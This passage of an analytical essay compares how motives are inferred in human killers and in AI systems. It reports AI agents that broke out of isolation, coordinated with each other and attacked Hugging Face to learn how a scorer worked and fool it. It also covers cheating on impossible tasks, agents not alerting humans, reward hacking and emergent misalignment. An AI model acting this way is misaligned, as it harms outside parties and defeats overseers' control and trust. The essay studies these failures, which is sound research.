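Delusions resist correction partly by definition. The psychologist Milton Rokeach saw how firmly people can hold such beliefs when, in 1959, he brought together three patients at a hospital in Ypsilanti, Michigan, each of whom believed that he was Christ. They met regularly for about two years, but each kept his own claim and explained away the others'. One said that the other two were dead and that machines inside them did the talking, while another dismissed the other two as patients in a mental hospital.

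Drugs sometimes weaken a delusion that argument cannot. If a patient's wish to kill fades along with the delusion, that supports the false-belief explanation. In 2014 Fazel and colleagues reported that Swedish patients committed 45 percent less violent crime when on antipsychotic drugs than when off them. This fits the idea that delusions cause some violence. But the drugs also calm people, and patients may be more willing to take them when their lives are going well, so the finding does not show that a change of belief reduced the violence.

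Someone may also give up a reason without giving up the plan. If a man who plans to attack a shopkeeper says that the shopkeeper cheated him, learns that this is untrue, and then says that the shopkeeper is a spy, he probably has some other motive. The motive could be hatred, but it could also be a delusion of persecution that he is trying to justify.

### Costly choices and private statements

Investigators can rarely set up a test like Welch's search, and after a murder it is too late, so they have to rely on choices the killer has already made. A large sacrifice shows that he cared a great deal about something, but not what it was. For example, a man who wanted to rescue children and a man who wanted to kill strangers might both risk their lives to enter the same restaurant.

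A choice is useful evidence if it makes sense on one explanation and would be foolish on another. A man who says that a transmitter is killing the neighbourhood probably doesn't believe it if he turns down a free flat on the other side of town, but probably does if he has sold his house at a loss to get his children away. Both choices are better evidence of what he believes than the care he took over the petrol, because they concern something other than the crime.

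People's statements about their motives can help distinguish between explanations that are consistent with their actions, but people lie. Suppose that 90 percent of killers who thought they were saving lives would say so, whether in court or in a diary. Suppose also that 60 percent of other killers would claim it in court, where it might help them, and 5 percent would write it in a diary that they expected nobody to read. The claim then multiplies the odds that the belief was real by 1.5 if made in court and by 18 if written in the diary. Before he set out, Welch texted a friend about sacrificing a few lives to save many. He had no trial to prepare for then, so the message is good evidence that he believed it.

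Liars also adapt to what their listeners expect. In 1979 Kenneth Bianchi, who had murdered a series of women with his cousin in Los Angeles, claimed under hypnosis that another personality had committed the crimes. The psychiatrist Martin Orne told him that real patients usually have more than two personalities, and Bianchi soon produced a third. Orne could detect the lie because he had deliberately given Bianchi false information. An examiner who unintentionally reveals what he is looking for may get the same kind of answer without realising that he prompted it.

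Private statements can also be meant to persuade. In October 1943 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, told Nazi leaders in secret at Posen, in occupied Poland, that the regime was exterminating the Jews. He said that it had to kill the children as well, because they would grow up to take revenge. He had less need of propaganda there than in public, so the speech is some evidence that he believed in the threat. But he may also have wanted his listeners to share the responsibility, which a claim of self-defence would have made easier to accept.

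Even an honest statement of motive may be wrong. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone who was asked directly whether it had made a difference said it had not. A killer who sincerely says that he acted to protect his people may be just as wrong about his motive.

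## How the distinction applies to AI systems that cause harm

Researchers can run an AI system thousands of times in the same situation, change one detail and run it again. They can often read the reasoning it writes before it acts, and examine the numbers inside it. Nobody can study a human killer this way, so researchers have a better chance of telling false beliefs, faulty planning and abnormal goals apart in AI systems. AI researchers usually compare a system's goal with the one its developers intended. This is a weaker standard than whether most people would abhor the goal, since an unintended goal can be harmless.

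### The CoinRun agent

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Di Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play it using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies but often missed the coin and carried on to the end.

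*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) uses its title term for an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal, and distinguishes this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. In one experiment, getting a coin and going to the end of the level required the same moves during training, so the rewards could not favour one goal over the other. When the paper repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the last fifth of each training level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere.

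Success rates can hide the fact that an agent is pursuing the wrong goal. In the tests that *CoinRun* (2023) describes, an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels. This doesn't show that it was even partly looking for coins, because an agent heading for the end of a level will often run into a coin on the way. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50 percent of levels, and the paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

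The CoinRun agent may have gone to the end of the level because it did not recognize the coin, rather than because it saw the coin and preferred the end. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) tests a CoinRun agent that can ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. When the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that its internal state did not represent the coin at all. If so, the agent had a gap in its world model as well as an unintended goal. Its success in training could not have revealed the gap, because it could reach the end of every level without representing the coin.

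### Emergent misalignment

Training can also change how a system behaves in situations that seem unrelated to the training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies it with a security flaw it doesn't mention. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

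The flawed code alone was not enough to cause the hostile answers. In another version of the training examples, the user said he needed insecure code for a computer security class. A model trained on those examples gave almost no hostile answers, although the code was the same. The difference seems to be that in the first version the assistant was deceiving someone who trusted it.

Later work looked for the cause inside the models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a pattern of internal activity associated with villainous characters in the model's training texts. Strengthening the pattern made a normal model give hostile answers. Retraining an affected model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its normal behavior. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared models before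 and after the narrow training. The internal changes on the training examples overlapped considerably with the changes on unrelated questions, so the training had not simply added a rule about one subject. None of the other training schedules they tried taught the narrow task as well while doing clearly less damage elsewhere.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that cheating can have similar effects. A model that learned to cheat on programming tests also became willing to sabotage safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but mostly did not develop the other bad behaviour.

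The abnormal-goal explanation seems to fit these models, since nothing in their training gave them false information about people or the world. But the effects of mentioning a computer security class and of permitting cheating fit another explanation, that training changed what the model takes its own role to be. A model that "believes" it is playing a villain and a model that values harm could give the same answers. Finding an internal switch for the behaviour doesn't show which explanation is right, because the switch might change either a belief or a goal.

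### Splitting errors into bias and variance

The affected GPT-4o gave acceptable answers about four times out of five, which raises the question of whether it had a stable goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, proposed a way to measure how consistent an AI system's errors are. They ran each system many times on the same task and split its error into two parts:

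error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the system's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how widely individual results scatter around that average. Incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it ranges from 0, when the system always makes the same mistake, to 1, when its mistakes cancel out on average.

Suppose a hospital program sets drug doses, and the right dose for a patient is 1 milligram. Over many runs the program gives 1.3 milligrams on average, so its bias is 0.3 and its squared bias is 0.09. If the variance is 0.01, the total error is 0.10, and the incoherence, which is the variance divided by the total error, is 0.1. A second program gives 1.1 milligrams on average, with a variance of 0.09. Its total error is also 0.10, but its incoherence is 0.9.

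The first program might give too much because it believes the patient is heavier than he is, or because its goal is to keep patients drowsy. Either would produce a dose of about 1.3 milligrams again and again. Low incoherence is therefore evidence against faulty planning, but it can't distinguish a false belief from an abnormal goal. It is also an imperfect test for faulty planning, because a planner that always rounds up will make the same error each time. Errors can also be inconsistent when the planning is sound, as when a program's beliefs vary because it reads the same smudged chart differently each time.

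Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open models from the Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real programming problems, and questions about how the model would behave if, for example, someone planned to disconnect it. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a version of the formula based on probabilities instead of squared distances, but other versions gave similar results.

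| What Hägele and colleagues compared | Effect on incoherence |
|---|---|
| Tasks that take more reasoning or more actions | Rises |
| Longer and shorter attempts at the same question | Higher in the longer attempts |
| A larger allowance for reasoning | Falls slightly, except for Sonnet 4 |
| The average of several answers | Falls |
| Larger Qwen3 models on easy questions | Falls |
| Larger Qwen3 models on the hardest questions | Stays level or rises, with a noisy trend |

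In another experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models came closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so their incoherence rose. The researchers concluded that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

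Averaging reduces variance because random errors partly cancel out. If the second hospital program ran nine times and gave the average dose, its variance would fall from 0.09 to 0.01 while its squared bias stayed at 0.01, so its incoherence would be 0.5. But a doctor cannot average doses that a patient has already received, and Hägele and colleagues make a similar point about AI systems whose actions nobody can undo.

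"The Hot Mess of AI" predicts that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will often resemble industrial accidents, and that consistent pursuit of a wrong goal will be less likely. It makes an exception for goals that developers train into a system by mistake, and raises the concern that bias (consistent error) would then come to dominate as the system improved.

### Criticism of the hot mess study

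The blogger RobertM argues in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that this kind of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. He imagines a model with a bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001. Nearly all its error is variance, so its incoherence is almost 1, but it hardly ever does anything wrong. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as highly coherent on the same measure. He also thinks the results on model size tend to count against the paper's case, since in most experiments larger models were no more incoherent than smaller ones.

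A member of the research team replied under his post that "coherence" had been a confusing word. The study measured whether errors agree across separate attempts, not how many errors a model makes or whether its errors within one attempt fit together. The researcher also conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligent AI. The paper now calls its measure "error-incoherence".

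Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, apologised for the blog post announcing the study but defended the paper. He pointed out that incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three settings the paper highlights. One of these was a survey in which some people ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and others ranked them by coherence. The survey therefore measured opinions about coherence, not the consistency of errors. He also said that even a highly capable model would be less dangerous if its unintended goals varied between runs.

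RobertM complained that the paper ignores AI systems that hide a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a system would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted, so its errors would show up as bias. This is true only if the system acts on the goal most of the time. If a harmful action is scored as 1 and a harmless one as 0, and *p* is the probability that the system does harm on a given task, then the total error is *p*, the squared bias is *p*² and the incoherence is 1 − *p*. A system that caused harm at random in one run out of a hundred, to avoid attention, would have an incoherence of 0.99. If GPT-4o after the insecure-code training had given hostile answers 20 percent of the time on every question, its incoherence would have been 0.8. A system can therefore have a high incoherence score because of a lasting tendency that it acts on only occasionally.

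The finding about longer reasoning is firmer, though its cause is uncertain. Harder questions take longer and produce more varied mistakes, so Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that this comparison may reflect the questions more than the models. A short chain of plausible reasoning might lead to only one or two possible answers, while a long one could lead to any of them. Incoherence would then rise with length even if longer reasoning did not make the models less steady.

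### The Hugging Face attack

The models in the hot mess study mostly worked alone on short tasks with known answers. In July 2026, hundreds of newer AI agents worked together for days on something their developer, OpenAI, had not authorised. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into a practice program through a specific weakness and retrieve a secret code as proof. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the target programs are impossible to break into that way. About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company had not meant to release.

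Researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents had already found a way to work out the secret codes without solving the exercises. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for taking a shortcut. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and then fool it.

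As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not included such a check. The agents could have passed by simply handing in the codes.

METR had AI systems classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
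| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of them were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 by solutions or records. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reported that Hugging Face's investigators thought the attackers were looking for solutions. On either account, breaking into Hugging Face was an instrumental goal. One leading agent had hoped that the company's systems might be connected to the exercises. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have stopped for another reason.

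### Which explanation fits the attack

Nothing in METR's report suggests that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face for its own sake, so an abnormal final goal like Boris's is a poor explanation for the attack. Their false belief helps explain it, much as Anna's belief about the transmitter explains her fire, but theirs was an ordinary mistake rather than a delusion. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the report's version on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that the published ExploitGym software includes such a check. An agent that knew this could reasonably expect OpenAI to use it.

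The false belief does not explain everything, however. Suppose that passing is worth 100 to an agent, that it gives the shortcut a 5 percent chance of getting past the scorer, and that it thinks information from Hugging Face would raise this to 20 percent. Let *w* be the value it places on keeping out of other people's systems. Then

EU(hand in the code now) = 0.05 × 100 = 5

EU(attack first) = 0.20 × 100 − w = 20 − w

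The agent attacks if *w* is less than 15. If it learned that no such check existed, handing in the code would be worth nearly 100, so it would have no reason to attack, but it would still cheat. An agent that cared enough about solving the exercise honestly would have reported that the exercise was impossible, whatever it believed about the scorer.

The agents are therefore best described as pursuing an ordinary task goal much too far, with a false belief that made attacking Hugging Face seem useful. Like a student who cheats in an exam, they wanted to pass more than they wanted to do the work. They were unusual in how little weight they gave to the limits of the task and to the company they were attacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". That is accurate if the goal was to test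 a particular skill, but the agents were trying to get a passing score.

Faulty planning is a weak explanation for the attack as a whole. The agents divided up the work, corrected one another's mistakes and kept to a common aim for days. But some of what they did was confused. METR found that they often joined in without a clear idea of how attacking Hugging Face would help, hoping to find something useful.

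Moral ignorance doesn't fit well either. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and a third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account. Such objections rarely changed what the agents did. METR found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none did. Like the prisoners who sorted acts into wrong and not wrong, the agents knew what other people would object to, though that may be all they recognised.

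Some agents must have had goals besides passing their own tests, because they risked failing, or gave up their remaining time, to run experiments that would help the others. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate in certain cases, which might explain this. Loyalty to a group is an ordinary goal too, and the remark about "peers" resembles Browning's account of the policemen who went on shooting because their comrades did.

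### How far the agents' reasoning can be trusted

The agents' written reasoning is rather like a killer's diary. The agents thought the scorer would read their actions but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, so they probably didn't write it to deceive the scorer. The reasoning may still leave out some of the causes of their actions, as people's explanations of their own choices do.

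METR's access was also limited. Its researchers could not run the main model again, so they could not test, for example, whether it would still attack if told there was no check. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR says this model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was examining and may have made them look better than they were. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

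The agents' willingness to cheat probably came from their training. METR had found the same attitude in earlier models, which, according to its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), knew that cheating went against what users wanted and did it anyway. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays an October 2026 article in Fortune, describes how Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors analyzed the July test. An agent that admitted defeat would get the same failing mark as one caught cheating. If a pass scores 100 and any failure scores 0, even a 1 percent chance of cheating successfully has an expected score of 1, which is more than the 0 for admitting defeat. If getting caught scored −100 instead, cheating would be worthwhile only with a better than even chance of success.

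Financiarul also describes an experiment in which Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes. The model then became more likely to break rules in new simulations, and in one of them it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers. This suggests that rewarding a system for exploiting loopholes can teach it to disregard limits in general.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, IBTimes UK reported. No court has yet tested the claim, and it does not mean that 80 attacks succeeded. If it is true, a mistaken belief about the scorer in one set of exercises could not explain most of those incidents, and a general readiness to ignore limits would become a more likely cause.
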